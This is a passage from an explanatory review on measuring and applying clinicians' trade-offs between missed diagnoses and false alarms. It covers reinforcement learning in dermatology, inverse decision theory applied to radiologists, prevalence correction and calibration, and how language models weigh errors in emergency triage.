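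*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by giving it points for its choices. Barata's team added a small network on top of the classifier. It received the classifier's probabilities and internal description of the image, chose a diagnosis, and got points from the table. Over many images, it learned to estimate how many points each diagnosis would earn, and then chose the one with the highest estimate.

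Sensitivity for melanoma rose to 79.5%, mostly because the program mistook fewer melanomas for moles. For basal cell carcinoma, it rose from 79.6% to 87.1%. Average accuracy across the seven diagnoses rose slightly, from 77.8% to 79.2%, but that average gives rare and common diagnoses equal weight, and the total number of wrong diagnoses rose from 298 to 333. The program recognised about 38 more cancers and made about 73 more mistakes on everything else. Nearly any dermatologist would accept roughly two such mistakes for each extra cancer recognised.

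In an online study, 89 dermatologists diagnosed images first on their own and then with the output of one of the two models. They also chose whether to dismiss each lesion, monitor it, treat it locally or cut it out.

| | No AI | Ordinary model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management chosen | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |

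The paper's headline figure, a 12.0-point gain in correct diagnoses, compares using the reinforcement learning model with using no AI. Compared with the ordinary model, the gain was 4.6 points for diagnoses and 3.6 for management. Two in every ten images were melanomas, far more than a dermatologist would see in practice, which favours a model that leans towards diagnosing melanoma.

Barata and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists did better because the new model was less overconfident, with its output spread more widely across the possible diagnoses. But that model estimates rewards, so what the dermatologists saw as probabilities presumably already included the experts' weighing of errors. A doctor can't easily separate the probabilities from that weighing, which is also true of the display that Gans considers.

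### What reinforcement learning added

A hospital could use the experts' preferences without any new training by applying a threshold to the ordinary model's probabilities. Barata's team also tested this, asking 12 experienced dermatologists for their own reward tables and thresholds in three situations. Two left out some of the thresholds, so the comparison uses ten. The baseline was a "naïve" model that acts on the most likely diagnosis.

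In the simplest situation, the only choices were to remove a lesion or dismiss it. The naïve model recommended removing 78.2% of the malignant and precancerous lesions, compared with 88.9% when thresholds were used and 88.0% with reinforcement learning. For melanoma alone, the figures were 68.4%, 85.4% and 82.5%, and the difference between the last two could easily be chance. Both methods mainly moved the model to a different point on the ROC curve.

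The second situation added local treatment and used all seven diagnoses. Of 307 lesions that needed treatment, the naïve model mismanaged 67, reinforcement learning 41, and thresholds 16. This count excludes harmless lesions that were treated needlessly, so it doesn't show that thresholds were better overall, but it gives no reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

Only the third situation favoured it. Here the program had to manage all the moles of 524 high-risk patients, who had 7,320 harmless lesions and 55 early melanomas, and it could also choose to monitor a lesion.

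| | Melanomas removed | Patients losing more than three harmless lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve model | 5 | 2 |
| Median expert threshold | 14 | 13 |
| Lowest expert threshold | 27 | 98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34 | 23 |

Compared with the lowest threshold, reinforcement learning removed seven more melanomas and put far fewer patients through repeated needless surgery. It monitored 11 of the other melanomas, which the experts considered acceptable, but it also monitored 3,045 harmless lesions, about six per patient.

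A change of threshold can't explain this gain, and the reward table may not either. The reinforcement learning model trained on lesions from the same group of patients, though never on the ones it was tested on, while the ordinary model trained only on the original photographs. The reinforcement learning model also assessed each lesion relative to the patient's other lesions, and a mole that looks unlike the rest is more suspicious. An ordinary model with the same data and context might have done as well.

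In theory, reinforcement learning adds little when the decision concerns a single lesion and the probabilities are calibrated, because the hospital can apply the table to them afterwards. Training on rewards can help if the probabilities are poor or if decisions affect one another, for example when a patient's fifth operation is worse than the first.

Reinforcement learning also has a practical disadvantage, since a hospital that changes R has to retrain the model, whereas it can change a threshold in seconds. The new R may also have little effect on the trained model. Barata and colleagues report that altering the table made little difference or made the results worse. In the simplest situation, the ten experts' own tables also led to more similar results than their thresholds did. The experts may agree more when they fill in tables, or the trained model may not have been very sensitive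 to what they wrote.

The table is still a good way to record preferences, whatever method uses it. It can cover several kinds of cancer and several treatments, which a single R cannot, and other people can read it and object to it. This table contained only doctors' preferences, but Barata and colleagues hope that doctors and patients will write such tables together in future.

Newer dermatology programs have adopted reinforcement learning more readily than they have adopted the experts' table. *Skin-R1* (2025) rewards a model for using the right format, diagnosing correctly at each level of detail, and telling malignant lesions from benign ones. *DermoGPT* (2026) gives partial credit for a diagnosis close to the right one and for agreeing with the lesion's visible features. These rewards mostly measure how correct an answer is, and they don't record how many needless operations dermatologists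 would accept to catch one more melanoma.

### When answers and behaviour differ

One objection to all these methods is that people may not act on the preferences they state. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, an Australian survey of women's preferences, acknowledges this of its own results, since patients are unlikely to face the choices it offered. Clinicians do face such choices, but one patient at a time, in a hurry, and with a possible lawsuit in mind. A radiologist who accepts six missed cancers in a table of 10,000 people may find it much harder to send home a woman who might be one of the six. Bhateja and colleagues add that people can be wrong about their own priorities, and suggest surveying them beforehand to make them think about what those priorities are.

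Comparisons may also measure something other than what the researcher intended. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons of language models' answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers on separate criteria. They concluded that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which answer is clinically safe. Metric elicitation is less exposed to this problem because the clinician sees only error counts and can't be swayed by good writing. But the layout of a chart could still influence the choice, as could the habit of looking only at missed cases.

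A gap between answers and behaviour doesn't show which is wrong. A radiologist may recall more women than the stated R implies because of the fear of lawsuits described earlier, or because of a habit of overestimating the risk of cancer. Software that copied those recalls would reproduce the effects of the fear or the misjudgement. But if the radiologist rushed through the questions, the recalls are the better guide.

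A hospital can easily check for the last possibility by repeating some of the questions a few weeks later and showing the radiologist what the answers would mean in practice. If the answers imply an R of 50, for example, the hospital would choose setting A. If the radiologist looks at the errors that setting A makes and asks for setting B instead, the first answers were probably not a considered view. If the radiologist stands by the answers, the hospital still has to explain the extra recalls, and for that it needs to look at the decisions themselves. A method called *inverse decision theory* infers R from those decisions.

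## Inferring the weighing from clinicians' decisions

*Inverse decision theory* is a way to infer how heavily a clinician weighs each error from the probability of disease and the clinician's decision. It reverses ordinary decision theory, which uses the probability and the weights to find the best decision. A hospital can apply it to existing records without questioning its radiologists. The main difficulty is that a decision also depends on how well the radiologist reads the image, so two radiologists with the same R can make very different decisions.

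### Starting from the standard of care

Researchers can often estimate how common a disease is and how accurate the tests are, but they struggle to put a number on the harm of an error, especially when it has to cover both money and health. *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) addresses this problem by assuming that a widely accepted way of treating patients is optimal, then looking for the values of those harms that would make it so.

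The group applied this to precancerous lesions of the cervix. A woman first has a smear. If it is abnormal, a doctor examines the cervix under magnification (colposcopy), takes a biopsy if something looks suspicious, and treats her if the biopsy is positive. In a conference abstract two years earlier, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2004), they took the accuracy of these tests from the literature and from a sample of 624 women, and found that skipping the biopsy would be better if treating a healthy woman cost less than 1.4 times as much as a biopsy.

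A simplified case shows where such a figure can come from. If seven in ten women with a suspicious colposcopy were healthy, and biopsies were never wrong, ten biopsies would prevent seven needless treatments, so preventing one would take about 1.4 biopsies. Doctors who insist on a biopsy before treatment must then consider a needless treatment worse than 1.4 biopsies.

The abstract also gives a lower bound of 0.0862 for the ratio of costs to benefits, as Metz defined it. In Metz's slope rule that ratio is 1/R, so R can be at most about 11.6. A rule that every doctor follows can give only bounds on R, because many values of R lead to the same rule. The method can't prove that the standard of care is right, because it assumes this. It can only show whether the values of R that would justify the standard are believable. Swartz and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports current practice.

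### From individual decisions to R

Decisions about individual patients can narrow R much further. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out when this is possible and how many decisions it takes. They first show that the losses assigned to the four outcomes reduce to one number, c, because doubling every loss changes no decision, and neither does adding the same amount to both outcomes for healthy patients or to both for ill ones. This c is the threshold p* = 1/(1 + R) from earlier, so a doctor who minimises expected loss acts whenever the probability of disease is at least c.

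The observer inverts this rule to infer R from the threshold c, using R = (1 − c)/c. If a doctor recalls everyone with a risk of 2% or more and nobody below it, c is 0.02 and R is 0.98/0.02 = 49.

Clear cases provide almost no information about c. If a radiologist recalls a woman with a 60% risk of cancer and sends home one with a 0.01% risk, R could be anything from about 1 to 9,999. A woman with a 2% risk is much more informative, because recalling her implies an R of at least 49 and sending her home implies an R below 49. Her case works like a comparison question in metric elicitation, except that the hospital can't choose which cases come up. Laidlaw and Russell prove that c can't be learned from any number of decisions if the right decision is always obvious, although researchers had expected uncertainty to make people's preferences harder to learn.

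### How many decisions it takes

If the doctor applies the threshold perfectly, the observer can estimate c to within a margin ε after

ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where δ is the accepted chance of missing that margin and p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. The product p_c × ε is the share of patients whose risk is within ε above the threshold, and there must be at least as many within ε below it. For 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is about 3.7, so the observer needs enough decisions to expect 3.7 patients just above the threshold and 3.7 just below. The estimate can be wrong by more than ε only if one of those two bands turns out to be empty.

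Suppose a radiologist's threshold is 2% and the hospital wants to estimate it to within half a percentage point, which puts R between 39 and 66. If 1% of patients have a risk between 1.5% and 2%, and another 1% between 2% and 2.5%, about 370 decisions are enough. If each band contains only 0.1% of patients, about 3,700 are needed. When patients' risks are spread evenly near the threshold, halving the margin doubles the number of decisions needed. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

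A radiologist in a screening programme can read that many mammograms in a year, but when the threshold c is low, a small margin of error in c produces a wide one in R. If c is estimated at 1%, plus or minus half a percentage point, R could be anywhere from 66 to 199.

Real doctors are also less consistent than the formula assumes. A radiologist may recall a woman with a 1.9% risk and send home one with a 2.1% risk on the same afternoon, so no single threshold fits both decisions. The observer then has to fit a curve in which recall becomes gradually more likely as risk rises, which takes more data. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that their analysis also assumes that the observer knows how likely disease is given what the doctor sees, which is rarely true in practice, and that people minimise expected loss, which they don't always do.

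One advantage over asking about error counts is that the observer can estimate R separately for different groups of patients. A clinician who thinks it worse to miss a cancer at 45 than at 90 will recall younger women at a lower risk of cancer than older women, and grouping the decisions by age will show this. Laidlaw and Russell suggest using the same approach to test for unfairness, such as whether an emergency doctor applies different thresholds to insured and uninsured patients. Separate estimates require hundreds or thousands of decisions for each group.

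### Doctors who ignore information

A doctor who overlooks part of the evidence can still reveal R. Suppose that a quarter of women have a family history of breast cancer, and that a radiologist with a threshold of 2% never looks at it. These are the risks for two invented types of finding:

| | With family history | Without | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fainter finding | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Clearer finding | 4.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

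The radiologist sends home every woman with the fainter finding and recalls every woman with the clearer one. No single threshold on the full risks can explain these decisions, because a woman with a 3% risk goes home while one with a 1.6% risk comes back. But the radiologist knows only the average risk for each finding, and the decisions fit any threshold on those averages between 1.5% and 2.4%, or an R between about 41 and 66.

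Laidlaw and Russell prove that this works in general and takes about as many decisions as before, as long as the observer knows what the doctor ignores. The software can then do better than the doctor by the doctor's own standard. It would apply the 2% threshold to the full risks and flag the women with a family history, whichever finding they have.

If the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores, the observer has to infer that from the decisions as well. The number of decisions needed then grows with the square of the precision, so halving the margin of error takes about four times as many decisions. Another mathematical condition must hold too, or the problem sometimes has no solution. If the doctor relies on only a few of many available pieces of information, the number of decisions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of pieces available.

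Conversely, the doctor may have seen something that the records lack. If a radiologist clears a suspicious spot because the patient mentions that a surgeon has already biopsied it, an observer with only the image will think that the radiologist tolerates a high risk of missing cancer. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a dataset of treatment decisions without the blood pressure readings that the doctors had. Inverse reinforcement learning is the wider family of methods that infer goals from a series of actions, and researchers have applied it to the treatment of sepsis and low blood pressure in intensive care.

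### Thresholds for individual doctors

Economists have estimated doctors' personal thresholds from insurance records. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) examines the decision to order a CT scan for a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung that is usually a blood clot. Doctors ordered the scan in 3.8% of the 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients in the data, and 6.9% of the scans were positive.

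A doctor's threshold for testing can be inferred from the patients the doctor only just decides to test. If 2% of those patients' scans are positive, the threshold is about 2%. Abaluck and colleagues found very large differences between doctors, and those who tested the most had the lowest share of positive scans. Under the researchers' preferred assumptions about costs and benefits, 84% of doctors tested too much.

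They also found that doctors often tested the wrong patients. Doctors gave too little weight to known risk factors in a patient's history and sometimes too much to symptoms. In the study's simulations, ending overtesting would raise the net benefit of the scans by 60%, while weighing the risk factors correctly would raise it by more than 300%. Doctors also tested black patients less often than others, although black patients were at higher risk. Doctors may have misjudged that risk, or some of them may care less about missing a clot in a black patient. Either would produce the same records, so an observer who assumed that doctors judge risk correctly would conclude that they care less.

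The method allows doctors to differ in their thresholds and in the patients they see, but assumes they are equally good at ranking patients by risk. This assumption is hard to believe for a decision that depends on reading an image.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

In the pneumonia study mentioned earlier, *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) assumed that radiologists could differ in both skill and values. They found that a fixed threshold for everyone would do harm. They started with 5.5 million chest X-rays ordered by emergency departments in the US veterans' health system between 1999 and 2015. They excluded repeat X-rays and radiologists with very few cases, which left 4,663,840 X-rays read by 3,199 radiologists.

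Some radiologists might diagnose pneumonia more often simply because more of their patients have it. The study avoids this problem because an X-ray usually goes to whoever is on call. Among patients who arrive at the same hospital at similar times, the assignment to a radiologist is therefore largely random, so every radiologist should have about the same share of patients with pneumonia.

The team counted a case as missed if a patient received no pneumonia diagnosis at first but a veterans' facility recorded one between 12 hours and ten days later. They couldn't observe false alarms, because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient who has taken antibiotics ever had pneumonia. But they could infer them, because random assignment gives each radiologist about the same share of patients with pneumonia. If that share is 5% and a radiologist misses pneumonia in 1% of patients, the radiologist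 must have diagnosed the other 4%, and any further diagnoses are false alarms.

Radiologists who diagnose pneumonia in more patients also miss more cases. For every 100 extra patients they diagnosed, about 29 more went home with pneumonia that nobody had diagnosed. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the share diagnosed from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the share missed from 0.2% to 1.8%. If radiologists were equally skilled, they would all be on the same ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer. Differences in values alone therefore can't explain this pattern, and the radiologists who diagnose more must be worse at telling who has pneumonia.

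To estimate R, the team added a model of what radiologists see. Each patient has an underlying severity that follows a bell curve, and patients above a certain level have pneumonia. The radiologist sees the severity with some noise. Skill is the correlation between what the radiologist sees and the true severity. It averages 0.85 and runs from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. Each radiologist then chooses the cut-off that minimises false alarms plus R times missed cases.

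The average R was 6.71, which means diagnosing pneumonia once its probability reaches about 13%. R ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 7.91 at the 90th, which correspond to thresholds of about 15% and 11%. Giving all radiologists the same skill would remove 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates. Giving them all the same R would remove 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and make no significant difference to miss rates.

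### How lack of skill can look like caution

The study's formula for the best cut-off shows how an observer could mistake a difference in skill for a difference in values. The table applies the formula to two radiologists who both have an R of 6.71, one at the 10th percentile of skill and one at the 90th. Each reads 10,000 X-rays from patients who might have pneumonia, and about 510 of those patients have it.

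| | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | about 1,180 | about 950 |
| False alarms | about 820 | about 490 |
| Missed cases | about 150 | about 50 |
| R inferred by assuming average skill | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The less skilled radiologist is less sure whom to send home, and so is right to diagnose more people, but still misses three times as many cases. An observer who looks only at diagnosis rates and assumes that both radiologists have average skill will conclude that the less skilled one puts more weight on missed cases. The inferred weights, 5.2 and 7.5, are about as far apart as the 10th and 90th percentiles of radiologists' actual weights.

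Software that adapted to each radiologist in this way would flag patients at probabilities above 11.7% for one and 16.2% for the other, although both want a threshold of 13%. Imitating their decisions directly would be worse, because the software would also learn to miss the 150 cases that the less skilled radiologist misses. It should apply the R of 6.71 that both radiologists share to its own calibrated probabilities.

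The study's policy simulations also suggest that a hospital has more to gain from improving skill than from adjusting thresholds. Giving each radiologist the best threshold for their skill brought only a small benefit. Combining the readings of two radiologists achieved 35% of the improvement that eliminating all errors would bring. This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the two make independent mistakes, but it is still an argument for using software as an extra source of evidence before worrying about each radiologist's personal R.

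### Testing the assumptions

All of this depends on patients reaching radiologists more or less at random. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient received a diagnosis, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist was one who diagnoses many people. Patients were not perfectly balanced between radiologists across all 104 hospital groups, so the team repeated the analysis in the 44 groups where patients' ages did not differ significantly between radiologists. The puzzling relationship was slightly stronger there, with 34 extra missed cases per 100 extra diagnoses instead of 29. It also held with all 1,024 combinations of ten sets of control variables.

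Counting missed cases through return visits may also be a weakness, because a patient whose pneumonia worsens may go to a different hospital. The results were similar for patients who mostly used veterans' hospitals, and when the team counted missed cases only among patients likely to be admitted. Some patients also develop pneumonia after a correct all-clear, so the team estimated their share at 2.6% and allowed for it.

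The evidence for the exact value of R is weaker. Each radiologist provides only one point on an ROC curve, and R depends on the curve's slope there, which can't be determined from one point. The slope is estimated by assuming that severity and noise follow bell curves. Even under that assumption, the standard error of the average R is 1.69, so a 95% interval runs from about 3.4 to 10. The uncertainty about the average is wider than the estimated differences between radiologists. The finding that skill varies is much more secure, because it follows from the diagnosis and miss rates without assuming bell curves.

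In this study, "values" also covers everything other than skill that moves a radiologist's threshold, including fear of lawsuits and false beliefs about one's own ability. A radiologist who overestimates their skill will feel sure about too many patients, diagnose too few, and appear to have a low R. Chan and colleagues show that their data can't distinguish overconfidence from a real difference in values. When they assumed instead that everyone has an R of 6.71, their estimates implied that the less skilled radiologists overestimate themselves. A hospital should treat the two cases differently, because it could correct overconfidence with feedback but might want to respect a considered view about missed cases.

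### Data that would separate skill, beliefs and values

In breast screening, unlike in the pneumonia data, follow-up tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer. These tests identify false alarms, and interval cancers reveal many of the misses. But interval cancers are rare. At the rate in the control group of the Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year would be involved in about nine. Estimating one radiologist's skill would therefore take years, during which that skill might change.

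More points on the same radiologist's curve would show its slope without any assumption about bell curves. Rating each image from 1 to 5, as in the older ROC experiments, provides several points at once. Chan and colleagues mention another possibility, observing the same radiologist when the cost of a diagnosis changes but skill does not.

To separate beliefs from values, a hospital could ask radiologists to state a probability with each decision. Suppose a radiologist overestimates risk, giving 2% for women whose real risk is 1%, and recalls every woman given 2% or more. The outcomes show that recall starts at a real risk of 1%, which suggests an R of 99. The stated probabilities show that the radiologist meant to start at 2%, so R is 49. If the overestimate is an honest mistake, software with calibrated probabilities should use 49. This method requires the stated probability, the decision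 and the eventual outcome for the same patients, and few hospitals record stated probabilities.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) applies this combination of stated probabilities and decisions to language models. It estimates how heavily a model weighs false negatives against false positives, checks what share of the model's decisions fit that estimate, and compares the estimate with the weights the model reports when asked. The same three steps would work with radiologists. The chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists already included the first step and found a median R of 2, well below the 6.71 from the veterans' hospitals. The studies examined different decisions, so the gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

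Another approach is to remove apparent errors and infer clinicians' values from the remaining decisions. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) inferred clinicians' goals from intensive care records, discarded the treatment histories that departed most from the consensus, and inferred the goals again from the rest. The effect of discarding histories varied by disease and patient group. This method may remove real mistakes, but it may also remove good decisions that depart from the consensus. Among the veterans' radiologists, for example, an unusually low diagnosis rate was often a sign of high skill. The method would also miss mistakes that most doctors make, such as giving too little weight to a patient's history.

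### An aid that follows the radiologist's eyes

Software can also adapt to individual radiologists without estimating R. In SPIE's *Developing personalized decision support tools in radiology*, Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a detection aid for mammograms that changes its threshold according to where the radiologist has looked. An eye tracker recorded how long the radiologist spent on each spot, how soon they first looked at it, and how often they came back to it. The software then followed three rules:

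- If the radiologist reported a spot, it used a lax threshold there.
- If the radiologist looked at a spot for a long time but didn't report it, it used a moderate threshold.
- If the radiologist looked at a spot briefly or not at all, it used a strict threshold, to avoid too many false marks.

Six radiologists reading 20 single-view mammograms unaided had an average sensitivity of 85.7%. As a second reader, the ordinary version of the software would have raised it to 89.3%, and the adaptive version to 94.1%. Half of the radiologists would have gained no more from the adaptive version than from the ordinary one. The percentages fit a test set with 14 lesions. If there were 14, the adaptive version's advantage over the ordinary one is four extra detections across all six readers. That is too few to show that the method works, though it justifies a larger trial.

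The rules respond to the radiologist's attention, but the designers chose the three thresholds without asking how many false marks a radiologist would accept to find one more cancer. The third rule is also questionable because it makes the software least likely to mark a spot the radiologist never looked at, and only a mark could correct such an oversight. A strict threshold there makes sense if false marks take a lot of effort to dismiss and radiologists look at nearly all lesions, but a radiologist with a high R might well want a lenient one.

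In a follow-up on the same data, the researchers combined the gaze measurements with features of the image and could predict when a radiologist was likely to make an error. Grouping the radiologists by experience did not capture how individuals behaved. Gaze data might help with the problem in the pneumonia study because they give some indication of why a radiologist missed a lesion. A miss gives no information about R if the radiologist never looked at the lesion. If they studied it for several seconds and then dismissed it, they may have underestimated the risk or applied a high threshold, and a stated probability would help distinguish these explanations.

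## Whether a system keeps to the balance it was given

After a hospital chooses an R, the threshold of 1/(1 + R) reflects that choice only if the software's probabilities are accurate. Suppose R is 83 and the software flags everyone with a stated risk of 1.2% or more, but overstates every risk threefold. It then flags people whose real risk is 0.4%, which is the threshold for an R of about 250, even though the settings screen still shows 83.

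### Correcting for prevalence

A program's probabilities become inaccurate most predictably when the prevalence of the disease changes. The probability it gives depends partly on how suspicious the image looks and partly on how common the disease was in the training data. Developers often train on collections of images in which disease is far more common than in screening, because the program needs many examples of cancer.

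The correction uses odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of disease in the new population) / (odds of disease in the training data).

Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data had the disease, and the program gives a new patient a probability of 20%. The patient's odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and the training odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111. Dividing the patient's odds by the training odds gives 2.25, so this result is 2.25 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. In a screening programme where 0.6% of people have the disease, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 0.006/0.994 = 0.00604. Multiplying by 2.25 gives odds of 0.0136, or a probability of about 1.3%.

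At R = 83, this patient is only just above the threshold. A hospital that skipped the correction and flagged every stated risk above 1.2% would actually flag everyone with a true risk above 0.065%, which corresponds to an R of about 1,500. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a hospital uses a program trained on screening data in a clinic where 6% of patients have cancer, the uncorrected threshold corresponds to an R of about 8, and the program will miss cancers that the hospital wanted it to flag.

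*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recommends both recalibrating the program and resetting its decision rule after such a change. Its method needs only an estimate of the new prevalence, not labelled local images, and works with any program that gives scores. But an error in that estimate causes a matching error in R. If a hospital assumes a prevalence of 0.6% and the true figure is 0.3%, its software acts as if R were twice as high as intended.

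*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that shows how much prevalence matters. Eleven teams built programs to find early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. About one in eight of the test images showed early cancer. At a sensitivity of 90%, 32% of the winning program's flags were right. When the organisers resampled the images to a more realistic ratio of one cancer to 100 normal images, only 3.5% of the same program's flags were right, or about 28 false flags for each correct one. Applying the odds correction to the original 32% gives 3.3%, so a hospital could have worked out the fall in advance. Only two of the teams explicitly calibrated their programs after training. The main score gave them little reason to, because it fixed the sensitivity at 90% whatever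 probabilities a program produced.

### When the disease looks different

The correction is valid only if the disease looks the same in both places and differs just in frequency. This is true when the same images are resampled, but it may not be true at another hospital. Women who come to a clinic with a lump tend to have larger tumours than women at screening. A program trained on the clinic's images may give a faint tumour on a screening image a very low score, and adjusting for prevalence will not help the program distinguish that tumour from healthy tissue.

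The area under the ROC curve can reveal this problem because it does not depend on prevalence. One team in the Barrett's competition averaged 0.946 with its program on held-out training images, but only 0.771 on the organisers' private images. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals and the private images from 12, so differences in equipment and technique probably explain part of the fall. With only 158 cancer images to train on, the program may also have learned some of them too closely.

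Correcting for prevalence would be a mistake for some programs. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, distinguish between recognising a disease from its signs and forecasting an outcome from its causes. Suppose a program predicts future cancer from age and family history. An older population will have more cancer, but each person's predicted risk may already be right because the program has taken age into account. Correcting for the higher prevalence would then count age twice.

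### Testing over a range of prevalences

A hospital buying software may not know its prevalence exactly, and the figure may change. Flores and colleagues therefore propose scoring a program over a range of prevalences:

1. Choose R, and the lowest and highest plausible prevalence.
2. For each prevalence in the range, correct the program's probabilities and apply the threshold for R.
3. Calculate the net benefit at that prevalence.
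4. Average the results, spacing the prevalences evenly on a logarithmic scale of odds.

With that spacing, the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has about half its weight on each side of 1 in 1,000. Flores and colleagues derive a formula that gives the average directly from the individual patients' scores, without repeating the calculation for every prevalence.

A simplified version with fixed settings shows why the range matters. At R = 83, settings A and B from the earlier programme are tied when 0.6% of people have cancer. At a prevalence of 0.3%, B is worse by the equivalent of three cancers per 10,000 people, and at 1.2% it is better by six. On average over that range, B is better by about half a cancer. A hospital that expects its prevalence to fall might still sensibly choose A, so it should look at the results across the range as well as the average.

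The method also shows where calibration matters. For a program trained at a prevalence of 10%, with R = 83 and a true prevalence between 0.3% and 1.2%, the right cut-off on the program's original scale is between about 10% and 31%. Confusing 60% with 90% would not affect any decision, because both are above that range.

Flores and colleagues object to the area under the ROC curve partly because it ignores calibration. In their example, which uses predictions of death in intensive care, the area was larger for African American patients than for white patients, and the predictions better separated those who died from those who survived. But the stated probabilities were badly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The public dataset included too few African American patients to support a general conclusion. Their proposal also handles uncertainty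 about R less neatly than uncertainty about prevalence. Averaging over both produces formulas that are hard to interpret, so it is simpler to fix R and repeat the test for each value that people in the hospital hold.

### Reporting the risk as well as the label

None of this is possible if the software reports only its most likely diagnosis. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give a hypothetical example of a patient with chest discomfort:

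| Possible cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days | Contribution to the patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 2.7% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Torn aorta | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |

The patient's overall risk is the sum of the last column, about 5.6%. If a system passes on only the label "reflux", the next person will assume a risk of 0.1%. Anyone with an R above about 17 would investigate further at 5.6%, but at 0.1% only someone with an R above 999 would.

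In the mammography example, a program gives a 70% probability that a radiologist would call a finding "probably benign" and a 30% probability that the radiologist would put it in the next higher category. If 1% of findings in the first category and 6% in the second are cancer, the risk is 2.5%, which is above the 2% limit for "probably benign". If the program moves from a site where the two categories occur in a ratio of 90 to 10 to one where the ratio is 60 to 40, correcting for the new ratio changes the probabilities to 28% and 72%. For the same image, the risk rises to 4.6% and the higher category becomes the more likely label.

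This calculation requires calibrated probabilities for every diagnosis, and it assumes that the diagnosis captures everything relevant to the outcome. If a patient with a suspected torn aorta is already in shock, the average risk for torn aortas understates that patient's risk. Humpherys and Jones acknowledge that the weighted average can then be worse than a well-chosen label. They also suggest a fairer alternative to compare with the weighted average, the measured death rate among patients *labelled* as having reflux, since that group includes patients whose torn aortas were missed.

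The mathematical argument does not show that doctors decide better when they see the calculated risk. In the earlier chest X-ray experiment, seeing probabilities did not make radiologists more accurate on average. But a system that calculates the risk can apply the hospital's threshold to it, even if the doctor sees only a recommendation.

### The cost ratios behind language models' triage decisions

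This problem is harder to see in language models because they often recommend an action without giving a probability. An earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48% of clear emergencies and about 10% of the other cases to an emergency department. It could have failed to recognise the emergencies, or recognised them but put too little weight on missing one.

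To separate these explanations, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, applied inverse decision theory to 18 model configurations. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash, each at three levels of reasoning. Each model estimated the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, decided whether the patient should go. The researchers then found the R that best explained each model's decisions, given its own probabilities. They also had the models decide again under seven stated ratios, which ranged from a missed emergency being 100 times less serious than a needless visit to 100 times more serious.

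The main test used 576 written cases, 64 of them emergencies. A larger set of 1,248 cases, 640 of them classed as emergencies, included textbook emergencies and cases where doctors were unsure how urgent the problem was. The models ranked patients well, with areas under the ROC curve of at least 0.95 on the main set and 0.86 on the larger one. When the prompt stated no priorities, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94–100% of the clear emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies when the prompt weighted a missed emergency five or ten times as heavily as a needless referral, and it made no more needless referrals.

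A change of threshold alone can't explain that last result, because it would have raised false alarms too. Yamin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, so the service may not have applied any single R consistently. They could not reproduce the service itself because its instructions are secret. The 64 emergencies in the main set also come from only four scenarios, each with 16 versions that differ in details such as the patient's race and sex.

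When the prompt stated a ratio, the R recovered from the decisions usually moved in the right direction, but not always far enough:

- GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely moved when they had little or no reasoning.
- Claude models moved in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but by less than the prompt asked, especially at the extremes.

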